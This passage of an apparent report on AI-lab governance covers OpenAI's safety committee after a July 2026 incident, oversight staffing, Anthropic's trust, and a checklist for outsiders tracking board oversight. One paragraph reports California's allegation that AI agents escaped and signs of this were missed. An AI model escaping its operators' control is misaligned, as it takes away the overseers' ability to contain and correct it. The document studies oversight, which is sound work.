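| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement | OpenAI was briefing the SSC on its new controls, and the SSC was to oversee the review |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its findings | A description of the SSC's general role, with no dates or decisions |

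OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that it was "regularly briefing" the SSC on restrictions it had imposed after the attack, so the committee knew about the attack by then at the latest. Since the alert that led OpenAI to the attack came on 19 July, somebody probably told the committee quickly once the scale was clear. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about the warnings in May and June.

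Little has been published about what the committee then did. OpenAI said it would take the finished review to the SSC and to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. The committee might have demanded the pause and approved the restart, or executives might have decided both and told the committee afterwards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says only that the investigation and the fixes went through the company's established safety governance processes.

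The same report outlines a new procedure for misbehaving models. It will define which events employees must escalate, which teams must respond, and who decides whether to stop a test or restart it. As described, the procedure has no rule for when to tell the SSC. OpenAI could easily add one, for example that the committee must be told whenever responders stop a test or decide not to.

Kolter's testimony and the July incident are compatible because they concern different stages of work on a model. The delays he described came before releases. A committee can review every release carefully and still know little about the experiments that precede it. The SSC's written authority covers model development as well as deployment, so the gap seems to lie less in its legal powers than in the information it received or how it used that information.

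California's lawsuit against OpenAI may make some of the missing facts public. In the suit, filed in November, the state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight" and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI will have a chance to answer these allegations. The state could ask for the committee's minutes and briefing papers. Kolter's testimony about the delays also became public through a lawsuit. TechCrunch reported in September that he had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI did not answer a question about his view of them.

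### Staff for OpenAI's committee

When Kolter's role expanded in late 2025, one of OpenAI's sharpest critics described himself to Fortune (2025) as "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give out grants and run the organisation, and had no chief executive.

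The committee may still have help, since the Foundation can draw on the company's employees at no cost and some of them may prepare papers for the SSC. Their help is useful, but the company that the committee oversees decides their pay and promotion. An analyst who works only for the SSC could read raw test results full-time and tell Kolter which few pages he needs to see.

As far as is known, OpenAI has not directly answered the criticism about staff. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, which is not the nonprofit's job, so the remark doesn't prove that he dismisses its oversight role. The OpenAI Foundation has since advertised for scientists, grantmakers and operators. A job posting for someone to support the SSC would be a small but clear sign that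 it takes the criticism seriously.

A committee also loses information when the company reorganises the staff who supply it. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) dates the team's closure after the Hugging Face attack, while the *OpenAI Report Card* dates it just before. The head of safety systems also announced his departure in July. Even if every director had stayed, the SSC would have had to find out who could now provide the same information.

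OpenAI has since opened itself to more outside scrutiny. It disclosed further safety incidents in September, and in November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The SSC could compare the assessors' findings with executives' reports, provided the assessors can take a serious disagreement straight to the committee.

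OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require it to publish a report on its mission at least once a year. None had appeared by early September 2026. That month, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the first report to explain what the SSC had done about the Hugging Face incident, what resources the committee had and when it had delayed models. The first anniversary of the restructuring passed on 28 October, and OpenAI is not known to have published the report since.

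### What Anthropic's trustees can influence

Anthropic's trustees cannot halt a release themselves, but they can advise on one if they hear about it beforehand. In its 2023 account of the trust, Anthropic promised them notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. That would cover a merger, but it may not cover an ordinary model launch.

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could decide to go ahead with a model after assessing its capabilities. Before proceeding, they had to share their decision and the supporting report with the board and the trust. The trustees would therefore see the evidence in time to object, but only after the two executives had decided. Anthropic revises the policy from time to time, so the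 current version may differ.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress towards its charter under five headings and closes with two pages of commentary from the trust. Daniela Amodei writes of this progress in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year, so readers can see whether the commentary becomes more or less critical as trustees change.

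The limited release of Anthropic's Mythos model is a good test of the trustees' influence, because restricting a capable model costs money. Their advice probably made a difference if they recommended the restriction while executives still favoured a wider release. If executives had already chosen the restriction, the trustees' agreement shows only that they were consulted. News reports and company statements can describe either case as the trust "advising" on the release. To tell which happened, an outsider needs to know when the trustees received the test results, when they met, and what the executives were planning before that meeting. The trust could publish those dates without revealing anything dangerous about the model.

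### When a committee never intervenes

Boards rarely overrule executives, even when they are paying attention. Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach read the board minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government had a large stake for *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013). The boards disagreed with the chief executive on 2.5% of the issues they discussed, but asked for further information or an update on 8%. At that rate of disagreement, a board that considered twenty releases would approve all of them without disagreeing about 60% of the time, if each decision were independent of the others (0.975^20 ≈ 0.60).

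A run of approvals alone is therefore weak evidence about whether oversight works. Two committees could each approve ten models without delaying any. One might receive the full results three weeks before each launch, ask for two extra tests, and read a report from an outside evaluator who found no serious problem. The other might receive a two-page summary the night before. Only the first would have evidence that no delay was needed.

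When outsiders see no sign that a committee has intervened, they usually can't tell whether the models were safe or the directors were inattentive. They should say only that they have no evidence of intervention. The July incident allows a slightly stronger conclusion. The warnings in May and June were real, and OpenAI admits that some of them should have led to an earlier response, so intervention was needed. Either the committee did not hear about the warnings, or it heard and did not act effectively, and both would be failures of oversight.

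### A one-page check after a change of seat

An outsider can work through these questions in an afternoon. A proxy statement is the document a listed company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting. Anthropic has yet to send its first, and OpenAI will have to send one only if it lists its shares.

| Question | Where to look at OpenAI | Where to look at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the seat now, and does that person have a vote? | The Foundation's announcement | Form 8-K |
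| Why did the last holder leave? | The Foundation's announcement, or the director's own statement | Form 8-K for a director; the company's announcement for a trustee |
| Has the new holder tested AI systems or built safeguards for them? | The announcement and the person's published work | The proxy statement and the person's published work |
| What can the committee stop, and does that include tests? | The California memorandum; the SSC's contract if OpenAI publishes it | The committee's charter |
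| Which incidents must the company report to directors, and how fast? | The safety framework that SB 53 requires | The same |
| Does anyone work only for the overseers? | The annual mission report | The *Public Benefit Report* |
| Do the directors turn up? | The proxy statement, after a listing | The proxy statement, which names directors who missed more than a quarter of their meetings |
| Did the company publish its risk assessment when it released its latest model? | The model's system card | The same |
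| Have the overseers delayed a model or asked for more tests? | The annual mission report and court testimony | The trust's commentary in the *Public Benefit Report* |
| What did they do in the last serious incident? | The incident report | The same |

Where possible, each answer should be "yes", "no" or "unpublished", with the date of the document, and "unpublished" should not count as "no". A company may have good reasons to keep a test result secret, but it has much less reason to hide how many people work for its safety committee. Anything the company promised to publish but hasn't should be recorded separately. In September, for example, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a watchdog's complaint that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control.

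The check should be run within a month of the change and again after the new director's first major release. The first three answers should be available immediately. The others may still reflect her predecessor's arrangements, so the second round is needed to show whether those survived.
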